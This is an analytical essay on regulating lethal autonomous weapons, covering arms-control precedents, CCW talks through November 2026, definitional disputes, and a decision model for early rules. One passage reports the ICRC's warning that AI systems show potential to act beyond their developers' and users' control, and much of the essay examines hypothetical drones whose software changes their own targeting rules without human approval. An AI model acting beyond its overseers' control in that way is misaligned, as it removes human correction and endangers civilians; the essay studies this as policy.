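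No state has admitted placing a nuclear weapon in orbit, and nobody has proved that one did. A likely reason is that missiles on land and in submarines did the same job more cheaply and were easier to control. Inspection can't be the reason, because the treaty gives no right to inspect a satellite before launch. The restraint may not last, since in 2024 the United States said Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites from orbit, which Russia denied.

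### Lasers that blind

The precedent campaigners cite most often is the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, adopted in October 1995. States agreed to it after engineers had built such lasers but before armies had adopted them widely, so campaigners exaggerate when they describe it, as they sometimes do, as a ban on a weapon that did not exist. A Chinese company was already advertising a portable laser that could injure eyes two to three kilometres away, and the American armed forces had several prototypes, including one that soldiers could mount on a rifle. The Pentagon cancelled the rifle-mounted laser in the autumn of 1995.

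The protocol covers laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye or to an eye with glasses, even if that is only one of their combat functions. It defines permanent blindness as an incurable loss of sight beyond a stated degree. Armies can still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and disable optical equipment, and the protocol does not prohibit incidental blinding. It forbids using or transferring the weapons it covers, but not developing or possessing them, and it sets up no inspections.

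The rule seems to have held. Nobody has documented an army systematically blinding enemy soldiers with lasers, though pilots have reported eye injuries from lasers and armies use "dazzlers" that briefly overwhelm the eye.

The protocol also settled a legal argument. The law of war already prohibited causing unnecessary suffering, but American military lawyers had concluded in 1988 that using lasers against soldiers would not break this rule. Their conclusion is understandable, because it is hard to explain why an army may kill a soldier but not blind him. Others thought the rule already forbade these weapons. This disagreement is a reason to doubt governments that now say existing law is enough for autonomous weapons, since states can accept the same general rule and disagree about what it forbids.

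### Which conditions carry over?

| Weapon | Could outsiders recognise it? | Could armies do the job another way? | Did the states best able to build it accept the ban? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bombs from aircraft | Easily | Not far behind the front | Several refused in 1907 | Failed within a few years |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit | Not easily once a satellite was sealed | Yes, with missiles on Earth | Yes | No proven breach |
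| Blinding lasers | Often, from the beam and the sales literature | Yes, with ordinary weapons | Yes, though the United States only in 2009 | No documented systematic use |
| Weapon that can change its own framework of use | Not without its software | Mostly, with a more flexible order | No ban yet | |
| Autonomous weapon in the broad sense | Often not | Not always, under jamming or at high speed | No ban yet | |

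The ban on aircraft failed first, although they were the easiest of these weapons to see, so the precedents don't suggest that a ban holds because outsiders can check it. Both bans that held concerned weapons that armies could do without. Three precedents are too few to prove much, but this pattern is encouraging for a ban on rule-changing weapons, which most commanders have little reason to want. It is discouraging for a ban on every autonomous weapon in the broad sense, because armies facing jammers and fast missiles want many of those about as much as the governments of 1907 wanted aircraft.

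The laser protocol's definition would be hard to adapt to autonomous weapons. A blinding laser has a recognisable purpose, and its makers choose a wavelength and power suited to blinding. But a drone that picks its own targets may have the same parts as one that doesn't. Defining autonomous weapons by their design purpose would also conflict with the experts' characterisation of LAWS, under which that purpose is irrelevant.

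Inspectors could try to check the software instead. They might record its digital fingerprint and compare it a year later. The fingerprint is a short number computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A different fingerprint would show that the software had changed, but not what the new version does. With online learning, the fingerprint of the learned parameters would change on every mission, even if the weapon was behaving as its owner had promised. Inspectors would learn more by reading the code, but giving them access would also show a potential enemy how to deceive the drone. Much like the laser protocol, a ban would thus depend mostly on self-restraint, helped by leaks and by what investigators find in wreckage.

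### Reviewing a weapon while engineers are still designing it

States that are party to Additional Protocol I must already review weapons that do not exist yet. Article 36 requires them to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The duty begins with "study" and "development", so a government can't wait until the weapon is ready to buy. In a statement to the experts, Human Rights Watch (2026) objected to wording that might give such reviews less weight than other duties. The United States is not a party to the protocol but has reviewed its own weapons as a matter of policy since the 1970s.

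A lawyer reviewing the valley drone would first look for a treaty that specifically prohibits it, and find none. She would then ask whether its missiles cause unnecessary suffering, which ordinary missiles don't. She would find it harder to decide whether its users can direct it at military targets and limit its effects. For that, she would need test results showing how often the software mistakes a tractor for a troop carrier, and in what terrain and weather. She might approve the drone for open country only, or send it back to the engineers.

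Early in the design, a reviewer has few test results, but the weapon is still easy to change. If the plans would let the software enlarge the search area without anyone's approval, she can object before a programmer writes that function. A weapon that can change its own rules could therefore fail its review without any new treaty.

However, governments review their own weapons, need not publish the results, and may reach different conclusions about the same drone. Only a minority are known to have a standing review procedure. A review also applies existing law, so it cannot stop a weapon that the law permits.

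Article 36 works worst for a weapon that changes after the review. Suppose a ministry requires a new review whenever an update raises the software's rate of mistaking other vehicles for tanks by more than 0.5 percentage points. Ten updates that each raise the rate by 0.4 points would take it from 1% to 5% without triggering a review. If the ministry instead compared each update with the last version that lawyers reviewed, the second update would trigger a new review. But someone would have to measure the rate each time, which is difficult for a drone that learns in flight.

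The lawyers could instead approve a range in advance, such as any rate up to 2%, on condition that the software stops learning at the limit. They would then review the limit and the device that enforces it, as well as the weapon as tested.

### What the experts left out in September

The GGE's draft of December 2025 would have had states review significant modifications, but that provision was dropped. According to the automatic transcript of the preparatory meeting the week after the Group adopted its report, Ireland said that legal reviews after modification were among the elements lost in the experts' final deliberations. France listed them among the subjects that needed more work. The United States, which has a very different view of a treaty, also said that the Group had needed more time on when and how to review modified systems.

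The same United Nations transcript shows that the report dropped the measure that mattered most for the narrow category. Norway told the meeting that the final text did not include requirements for human authorisation of material changes to mission and target parameters, and France also listed limits on such changes as missing. Turkey's remarks on the last day had suggested that some limit on changes to mission parameters would remain. The Red Cross said that the text also lacked a prohibition on unpredictable autonomous weapons, although the prohibition had had broad support throughout the Group's mandate.

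Austria blamed the losses on the last-minute changes, whereas Norway said, more mildly, that some measures had not matured in time. Both accounts can be true, because under a consensus rule a measure cannot mature if one government refuses to accept it. Austria did not name the delegations responsible, but Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others.

Still, few had taken the report for granted. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, stressed that it matched no delegation's preferred outcome, and Germany, which had wanted more, called it excellent given the many ways the talks could have failed. The experts recommended that the Review Conference endorse their elements and decide by consensus how to continue the work.

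### Whether existing law is enough

Russia told the preparatory meeting that international law, including international humanitarian law, applies fully to weapons that use artificial intelligence, and that it had heard no convincing argument for preventive restrictions. It expects such weapons to reduce the harm of war. It accepts that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wants each state to choose its own form of control.

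Russia's argument about reducing harm is a serious one, because if software recognises a tank more reliably than a frightened soldier does, banning it could lead to more civilian deaths. In 1899 Crozier made much the same case for future aircraft. He was right that bombing would become more precise, but that took most of a century, during which bombing destroyed many cities. However, a drone can aim well without being able to redraw its own search area, so Russia's argument does not justify fully autonomous weapons in the narrow sense.

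The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) replies that existing law leaves gaps. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use. An army may lawfully attack the bus while it serves a military purpose, but an autonomous weapon with the bus on its target list may strike after the soldiers have left. The ICRC therefore wants to limit these weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The chair's earlier drafts contained this limit, but it was gone by July.

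The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would cover developing them as well as using them. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk hitting civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It adds that police forces and criminals might get hold of these weapons too. The first argument could weaken as software gets better at recognising whom not to attack, but the second would remain even if the software were very accurate.

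ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes autonomous weapons as "already a reality" and urges states to prevent unacceptable ones. The two positions are consistent because the first uses the broad sense of the term and the second concerns only some of those weapons, built or not. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, also rejects the word "hypothetical". These organisations are asking for a treaty that would mostly regulate weapons armies are already testing or using, and would ban some others early.

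### Whether to negotiate now

Austria argued that technology left no more time for general discussion, and that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. It said another mandate only to deliberate would not settle anything the experts had failed to settle in their last week. Austria and 41 other parties had already said in November 2025, in the United Nations' *Working paper submitted by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland* (2025), that the experts' draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. The 42 included France and Germany, which both have large arms industries.

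In September, the United States asked for a mandate of several years, with more meetings each year and smaller groups to work on particular legal and technical questions. It also wanted governments to voluntarily exchange information about how they apply the law to these weapons, which would be useful even if no treaty followed. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March that the United States and Russia opposed new binding instruments because they considered existing law sufficient.

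Singapore made a better case for patience. It said that many people would regard a binding treaty as the gold standard, but that a premature one would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building and using these weapons stayed outside. The balloon declaration of 1907 supports this. But if states accept this argument, a government that dislikes a treaty can delay it indefinitely by declining to join.

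Austria's proposed mandate to negotiate would have given the delegates a clearer goal, but it would not have removed the consensus rule, which had let a few of them cut the report. The ICRC argues that states can settle the outstanding issues during negotiations and should not use them as a reason for delay.

### How many states want a treaty?

The figures that campaigners and news reports give range from seven to 166, because they count support for different things.

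| States | When | What they supported | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 166 | December 2024 | A General Assembly resolution that led to talks in New York | Human Rights Watch |
| 163 | October 2026 | A First Committee resolution calling for states to negotiate an instrument | Anews |
| About 100 | November 2026 | Legally binding rules within a short time | Cyprus Mail |
| 76, of which 70 are CCW parties | September 2026 | Moving to negotiations | Human Rights Watch |
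| 47 | September 2026 | A joint statement that the experts' report should be the basis for negotiations | United Nations |
| 7 | Before the Review Conference | A formal proposal to negotiate a binding instrument | Khaama Press |

The First Committee is the General Assembly's committee on disarmament. The Assembly can pass resolutions by majority vote, so no single state can block them, but they don't oblige anyone to negotiate. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the 2024 resolution, while 15 states abstained. In the ICRC statement that Anews quotes, the 163 states called for an "instrument", which can be non-binding. The figure of about 100, from Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026), is therefore a better measure of support for a treaty.

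### The mandate of 21 November

The Review Conference met in Geneva from Monday 16 November until after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. The campaigners had asked for one year of negotiations on a new protocol. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on a binding instrument, but the proposal did not win consensus. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings. Diplomats told Reuters, in a report carried by Cyprus Mail, that they had spent hours overnight arguing over a few words.

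One of those words was "negotiate". The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thoni, said that some delegations objected to it and that states settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the task was to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. The group of experts is also to recommend the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

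In 2023 the parties told the experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The experts now have to produce the instrument itself. That is progress, because an instrument has to set out how the elements fit together, which a list can leave out. But if the experts again work by consensus, any government that opposes a treaty can block a recommendation for a binding one, and the two years could end with a political declaration.

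Nakamitsu said that the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. A diplomat from a country that wants new law told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse", which seems a fair assessment.

Supporters of a treaty have other routes. In September, Panama suggested that states look at Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference to consider a new protocol. The 70 parties that favour negotiations are a majority of the 128, so they could force a meeting, but they would probably still need consensus to adopt anything.

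Some observers and former military officials say that states should be ready to leave the UN framework, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. South Africa and Russia both warned against this, though of the two only South Africa wants negotiations. The mine ban has more than 160 parties, but the United States, Russia and China never joined, and several European countries near Russia have withdrawn since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Governments are less willing to give up a useful weapon when they expect to need it. A treaty that covered only weapons able to change their own framework of use would require them to give up much less, so more of them might sign it and keep to it. But it would cover almost none of the autonomous weapons now in service.

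## How should one reason about a weapon nobody has built?

Whether a treaty on rule-changing weapons is worth the trouble depends on facts about a machine nobody has seen. People usually argue about whether the machine is real, and their answers mix up five questions that need different evidence.

| Question | Evidence that helps to answer it | What people mistake for an answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
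| Is the concept coherent? | A detailed description without contradictions | No army has one |
| Is the weapon technically possible? | A prototype, or working parts and a known way to join them | No law of nature forbids it |
| Would anyone build it? | Budgets, contracts, doctrine, and what a commander would gain | Engineers could build it |
| How would others know? | How often outsiders get hold of software, orders and recordings | Nobody has reported one |
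| What should be done now? | The costs and effects of each possible rule, and a judgement about how much the harm matters | It does, or does not, exist yet |

A drone whose software redraws its own search area is a coherent idea, because we can describe each step it would take, but a drone that does something its programming makes impossible is incoherent. Counting the world's weapons could not tell us whether either idea is coherent.

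*If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007), a philosopher's critique of ethical writing about nanotechnology, distinguishes physical possibility from technical possibility. Something is physically possible if it breaks no law of nature, and technically possible only if people can build it. A machine that judges a crowded market as well as an experienced officer is presumably physically possible, since the officer is made of ordinary matter, but nobody has shown how to build one. Software that redraws a box on a map is technically possible today.

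A contract or a training manual would be better evidence that an army wanted the weapon than a prototype would, because most commanders seem to have little to gain from a weapon that changes its own rules.

A lack of reports is stronger evidence that a weapon does not exist if outsiders would probably have discovered it. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that some army already has a drone that changes its own list of targets, and a year passes without a report of one. If outsiders would have had a 90% chance of discovering such a drone, she should lower her estimate to about 1%, but if they would have had only a 20% chance, she should lower it to about 8%. The smaller correction is probably more accurate, because investigators need both the software and the launch order to recognise this ability, and they rarely get both.

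None of this determines what to do now. Two governments could agree that there is a 5% chance someone will build the weapon and still disagree about banning it, because one expects to fight a war soon and the other does not.

### Taking comfort from a definition that nothing meets

France's armed forces minister renounced fully autonomous weapons in 2019. Her promise allows the drone in the valley, though a listener could easily have concluded that no French weapon would pick its own targets.

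Although no weapon meets the definition of a fully autonomous weapon, a weapon can still do the harm that people associate with the term, because that harm does not come solely from the features in the definition. People mostly fear that a machine will kill bystanders because nobody checked its target, and a drone with frozen software and a fixed search area can do that. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia does not, as far as anyone knows, meet the French ethics committee's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system.

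When an official says that no such weapon exists, one useful check is to ask what the most dangerous weapon just outside the definition is. The official's statement is not very reassuring if the answer is a drone that hunts people by itself but is excluded only because it has a radio that works for three minutes.

Broad definitions can lead to the opposite mistake. The Phalanx gun counts as autonomous under a broad definition, but that doesn't mean a ship's crew should be as worried about it as villagers would be about a drone searching for tanks nearby.

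### From "if" to "when"

Nordmann criticises what he calls the "if and then" syndrome. A writer starts with a technology that might be possible, moves to a consequence that demands immediate attention, and by the end of the sentence is treating the technology as inevitable. In one of his examples, people may legitimately say that *if* we could ever conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. This gets shortened to the claim that anyone who doubts the research is complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

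The French committee comes close to this mistake. It sees no reason to assume that terrorists or certain states would refrain from using rule-changing weapons, and then calls such use "likely". Having no reason to rule something out is not a reason to expect it. Nordmann objects to a similar step by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who treats uncertainty about whether human-level artificial intelligence is impossible as a reason to prepare for it. Nordmann calls this a reversal of the burden of proof.

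In November 2026, the ICRC said that AI systems were showing their potential to act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them, and that there was therefore no time to lose in regulating autonomous weapons (ABC Color, *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas*, 2026). Such behaviour in software is a good reason to think it more likely that a weapon could do something similar. But it doesn't show that an army will put that software in a weapon, which depends on what armies want.

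Nordmann recommends first examining the present conditions that determine whether the "if" can come true. He contrasts speculation about enhanced humans with the response to global warming, where people first checked that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it. In this debate, that would mean finding out which armies fund drones that learn in flight before arguing about who would be to blame if one taught itself to attack ambulances. He also regards ethical attention as scarce. A delegate who spends a week on a machine with aims of its own has less time for the drones that armies are already testing.

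The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that a rule against speculation would leave scientists without ethical guidance until it was too late to be useful, and would also rule out some of the most important ethical projects. She thought people should concentrate on whatever would do the most good, not on whatever was most likely to happen. An unlikely outcome can be worth preparing for if it would be bad enough, which is why people buy fire insurance.

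Nordmann mainly objects to people exaggerating a probability, while Roache argues that even a small probability, honestly stated, may still justify attention if the harm would be severe. Both have a point, but Roache's view is hard to apply to a weapon nobody has built, because the severity is as speculative as the probability and an imaginative writer can always make it larger.

Nordmann's scepticism can also go too far. Paralysed patients using brain-computer interfaces could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 about four years later. Nordmann mocked the minutes of a workshop for extrapolating from this trend and suggesting that patients might communicate at the speed of speech by 2020. In 2023, two American teams reported implants that let paralysed people produce 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of conversation. The extrapolation was too optimistic, but it was closer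 to the truth than assuming that little would change. Bostrom's human-level AI also looks much less remote in 2026 than it did in 2007.

### Moving the boundary when a weapon comes near

An official might define a fully autonomous weapon as one without a link to its operators. When a drone without an antenna appears, he says a real one would also have to learn. A few years later a drone learns in flight, and he says a real one would choose its own goals. He can say every year that no such weapon exists, but his listeners no longer learn anything from this about what armies have.

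The French deputies de Ganay and Gouttefarde similarly excluded a South Korean sentry gun partly because it cannot move. But their definition was about choosing and engaging targets in a changing environment, which a fixed gun can do if people and animals wander past it.

Some changes of definition are legitimate. A 2016 French paper described a weapon with no link to the chain of command, while the definition France's ethics committee gave in 2021 required that the weapon be able to change its own rules. The new definition excludes Russia's antenna-less Molniya drone, but the committee adopted it five years before the Zaporizhzhia strike and for unrelated reasons. Someone who revises a definition honestly admits that a weapon has met the old one, and gives a reason for the new one that would have been just as good before the weapon appeared.

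Campaigners and journalists can instead broaden the definition. Newspapers that wrote about killer robots in Libya stretched it to cover munitions that a person may have been flying.

The simplest protection is to write down in advance what would count as a fully autonomous weapon. A government could publish a commitment to treat a weapon as fully autonomous if its software adds a type of target that no person has authorised. It could still change this criterion, but people would be able to see that it had.

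### Measuring real weapons against an extreme

A fully autonomous weapon can serve as a limiting case, as a frictionless slope does in physics. It may never exist, but we can still measure how far real weapons are from it.

Such measurements need numbers. One could be the share of a mission during which people can stop the weapon. That share is nearly 100% for a valley drone with a good link, 8% for the drone with the short-range off switch, and zero for a drone without a radio. Another could be the number of times the software has changed since anyone last tested it. A fleet that learns in flight may have a perfect radio link and still have changed hundreds of times. The two measures don't add up to a single score, and a weapon that is far from the extreme on both can still be dangerous if it carries a large warhead into a town.

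The comparison with physics has an important limit. Physicists can work back from the ideal slope to a real one because they know how friction changes the result, but nobody knows how the number of wrongful attacks changes as a weapon gets closer to full autonomy, and it may not rise steadily.

### Thought experiments

Thought experiments like the drone in the valley are good for testing concepts. The story of the fleet that lowered its own threshold, for example, shows that a weapon can follow the wording of its order and still hit five times as many wrong vehicles. But we can't use the story to estimate how often real learning software would behave that way, because its figures are invented.

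In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, Hansson accepts far-fetched examples in basic moral philosophy only insofar as we can assume that moral principles apply in such extreme circumstances, and he thinks that assumption needs its own defence. He finds unrealistic scenarios harder to justify in applied ethics, where they can distract people from urgent problems. An opinion piece from the Oxford Martin School is stricter, arguing that idealised technologies can yield only theoretical knowledge, never practical recommendations.

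Suppose a weapon never mistook a civilian for a soldier. If we would still object to it, our objection isn't only about mistakes, which is useful to know before arguing for a ban on weapons that target people. But this doesn't help us decide whether to buy a particular drone that does make mistakes.

Still, "never" seems too strong. A story can reveal a gap in a draft rule, such as a ban that a maker can escape by fitting a useless radio. Fixing the gap is a practical recommendation, and it depends on the rule's wording rather than on a forecast about technology. Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, also warn against judging all work in their field by its practical impact, since that could wrongly restrict speculative work. Grunwald, who studies how societies assess new technologies, accepts speculation about future technology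 if people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on, but he would call the result exploratory philosophy rather than applied ethics.

### War games and forecasts

A war game includes an opponent who is trying to win, which written arguments seldom do. People play the commanders on each side, and umpires decide what happens when their forces meet. To learn whether anyone would want a rule-changing weapon, organisers could offer one team two kinds of drone, one that stays in its search area and one that can extend it, and see which the players choose after a few rounds. They could also see whether the other team learns to lure the drone that can extend its area towards a hospital.

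But the umpires have to decide how often the drone makes mistakes, and nobody knows. Players will probably like the weapon if the umpires assume one wrongful attack in 1,000, but probably not if they assume one in five. So the game is evidence about what commanders would do at a given error rate, but not about the rate itself. Organisers can also protect the result they want. In Millennium Challenge, a large American exercise in 2002, the retired general playing the enemy sank much of the US fleet in a surprise attack. The organisers then refloated the ships and restricted what he could do.

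Expert forecasts are hard to compare if the experts define "fully autonomous weapon" differently. One expert may give a 70% chance of such a weapon by 2035 and another 5%, and they may disagree only about what the term means. A more usable question would ask about an event that can be checked. For example, by the end of 2035, will a government or two independent investigations report that a weapon used in combat attacked a type of target that no person had authorised, because its software had added that type to its target list?

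Someone who correctly predicts such a weapon will be marked wrong if nobody finds out that it exists. Forecasters earn their reputations on questions that come up often, such as elections, and nobody has a track record on weapons of this kind. A forecast can also change the outcome, if a government reads it and bans the weapon or starts a programme to build it.

### Breaking the capability into parts

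We can consider whether a rule-changing weapon will appear by looking at what it would require. Its software would have to change during a mission, in ways that affect which targets it attacks or where. It would have to be able to act on those changes without anyone's approval, and an army would have to be willing to use it that way.

To estimate the chance that all four parts will exist by some date, it is better to multiply the probabilities of each part given that the previous ones already exist. The parts may not be independent, because an army that wants one may want the others for the same reason, such as jamming that keeps its drones out of contact. If each part has a 50% chance and they are independent, the chance of all four is about 6%. If they always come together or not at all, it is 50%. Estimates can therefore differ by a factor of eight even when people agree on the probability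 of each part.

Parts are useful mainly because outsiders can sometimes see them before anyone has put them together.

| Sign | Why it matters | What else could explain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target recognition that keeps learning in a fielded weapon | The weapon may come to attack things that its makers never tested it on | A fixed test may check every update before it takes effect |
| Missions with no time limit and no abort channel | Nobody can end a mission that has gone wrong | A naval mine fits this description and never changes its rules |
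| Software that can enlarge an area or add target types without approval | This is the ability that the French committee's definition describes | The commander may have authorised the larger area beforehand |
| Certification rules that let targeting software change without new tests | Nobody would catch a harmful change | The rules may cover only trivial changes |
| Orders that give a weapon only a goal, such as "stop the column" | The software has to work out the limits for itself | An officer may enter the limits separately |
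| No record of what the software learned | Investigators can't reconstruct why it fired | The army may fear that the enemy will capture the record |

How much a sign should change our minds depends on how much more likely we would be to see it if the weapon existed than if it didn't. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst starts with a 5% estimate that the weapon exists. She would expect to find an on-board computer that can process images in 95% of cases if the weapon existed, but also in 60% if it didn't, because ordinary drones use such computers for navigation. Finding one should raise her estimate to only about 8%, which is why a photograph of a circuit board is weak evidence. Now suppose she would find learning software that adds target types in 80% of cases if the weapon existed and in 4% if it didn't. Finding that software alone should raise her estimate from 5% to about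 51%.

If a government published how its weapons behaved on each of these points, the signs would be easier to interpret. But it would also tell its enemies which drones they could safely jam, so we shouldn't treat a government's silence as an admission.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting for clearer signs can make a technology harder to control. *The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) describes a dilemma that applies to new technologies generally. Early on, people can still change a technology easily but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

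Before an army fields the valley drone, nobody can say how often it will hit the wrong vehicle in a real war. Ten years later the army may know, but by then the drone may be hard to give up, because the army may have 100,000 of them, factories that depend on the orders, officers who have trained with nothing else, and an enemy with as many. Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026) reports that Cordula Droege, who directs the ICRC's work on international law, warned about this second problem after the November conference. She said that if these weapons stay unregulated, they will be much harder to bring under control later.

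A ban on rule-changing weapons would be easier to agree on than a ban on weapons that are autonomous in the broad sense, but harder to justify with evidence. Weapons in the broad sense already have makers, users and defenders. According to ABC Color, Russia, the United States and Israel were the main states that blocked a binding result in November. All three have developed weapons that can select and engage targets. As far as anyone knows, nobody makes, uses or defends rule-changing weapons.

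The dilemma is less hopeless than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, points out that industrial democracies have controlled many technological risks rather well. One reason is that a new technology can cause harm in a familiar way. Regulators could know what a new engine's exhaust would do to lungs without fully understanding the engine. Likewise, people can know what a missile from a rule-changing drone would do to a bus without having seen such a drone in action.

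The article gives civil aviation and nuclear power as examples of success by another route. Engineers could not calculate every way such complex systems might fail, so they built in several layers of protection, and a fairly small number of competent organisations ran the systems and learned from one another's failures. Collingridge had considered nuclear power the clearest case of his dilemma. Nuclear power's worst accident, at Chernobyl, killed about 35 people within a short time and will cause an estimated 4,000 early deaths from cancer. The article compares this with about 13,200 deaths from coal-fired power stations in the United States in 2010 alone.

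Layers of protection would suit drones too, but the other conditions are mostly missing. Small workshops can make drones, armies hide their accidents from one another, and enemies try to cause more. According to the article, risks are hardest to manage when they depend strongly on how people and governments respond to an innovation, or when the technology is diffuse and poorly defined. Autonomous weapons seem to fit both descriptions.

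According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge wanted people to choose technologies that they could correct later, keep several options open, and prefer designs that tolerate mistakes, rather than rely on better predictions. They complain that many writers cite his dilemma and ignore these remedies. An army could apply them by buying more than one type of drone, fitting a radio receiver even where it doesn't expect to need one, and letting each approval lapse after two years unless someone renews it. A treaty could include a date for revising its definitions.

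Software is easier to correct than a reactor. Engineers can update 10,000 drones overnight, provided the drones can still receive the update and the government wants to send it. These weapons are hard to change mostly because governments fear that their enemies won't make the same change.

### When is it worth acting early?

Suppose governments can adopt a rule against rule-changing weapons now, or wait and adopt one only if such a weapon appears. Either rule imposes a burden of 1 unit, in negotiation, inspection and lost military options. If the weapon appears and no rule is in place, it causes 20 units of harm. An early rule would prevent 30% of that harm. A late rule would prevent only 10%, because by then armies would have the weapon and want to keep it. Let *p* be the probability that the weapon appears.

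If governments act early, they pay 1 whatever happens, and with probability *p* they also suffer the remaining 14 units of harm. Their expected loss is 1 + 14*p*. If they wait, they pay nothing unless the weapon appears, in which case they lose 1 for the rule and 18 in harm, so their expected loss is 19*p*. Acting early is better when

1 + 14*p* < 19*p*, which means *p* > 0.2.

If the early rule prevents only 15% of the harm, perhaps because the states most able to build the weapon do not accept it, the expected loss from acting early is 1 + 17*p*, and the threshold rises to 50%.

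| Probability that the weapon appears | Act early, preventing 30% | Act early, preventing 15% | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2.4 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| 40% | 6.6 | 7.8 | 7.6 |
| 60% | 9.4 | 11.2 | 11.4 |

In general, if a rule costs *C*, the harm is *H*, and the early and late rules prevent shares *e* and *l* of it, with *e* greater than *l* and *Hl* greater than *C* (otherwise a late rule would not be worth adopting), acting early is better when

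*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*(*e* − *l*)).

The formula shows why the disagreement between Nordmann and Roache matters. Someone who treats "if" as "when" sets *p* at 1, which makes acting early look right in both versions of the example, even if the true probability is 10% and waiting is better. But if the harm is 200 instead of 20 and the early rule prevents 30% of it, the threshold falls to about 2.4%, so even an unlikely weapon can justify an early rule.

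It also shows that other questions may matter more than the probability. The threshold rose from 20% to 50% because the early rule became less effective, although nobody's view of the technology changed. Diplomats who disagree about whether the weapon is hypothetical might do better to discuss which states would join and what an inspector could see.

The model treats *p* as fixed, although a rule might change it. If an early rule made the weapon a quarter less likely to appear, the first threshold would fall from 20% to about 12%. A rule could also make the weapon more likely to appear, by drawing attention to it or driving a programme into secrecy.

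Waiting also depends on somebody noticing that the weapon has appeared and on governments then agreeing to a rule. If that happened only half the time, the expected loss from waiting would rise to 19.5*p*, and the first threshold would fall slightly, to about 18%. The change is small because a late rule would do little to reduce the loss anyway.

The model has only one round, whereas real governments can adopt a weak rule now and strengthen it later, or spend a little on watching for the signs before they decide. It adds up losses regardless of who bears them, though the government that gives up a military option and the villagers under the drone are usually in different countries. It also counts any benefit of the weapon, such as fewer civilian deaths if its software were more accurate than soldiers, only as part of the 1 unit lost by adopting the rule. A government that expected large benefits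 would put that figure much higher. If it were 4, with the other figures unchanged, a late rule would not be worth adopting, because it would prevent only 2 units of harm. The expected loss from waiting would then be 20*p*, against 4 + 14*p* for an early rule that prevents 30% of the harm, so acting early would be better only if *p* exceeded about 67%.
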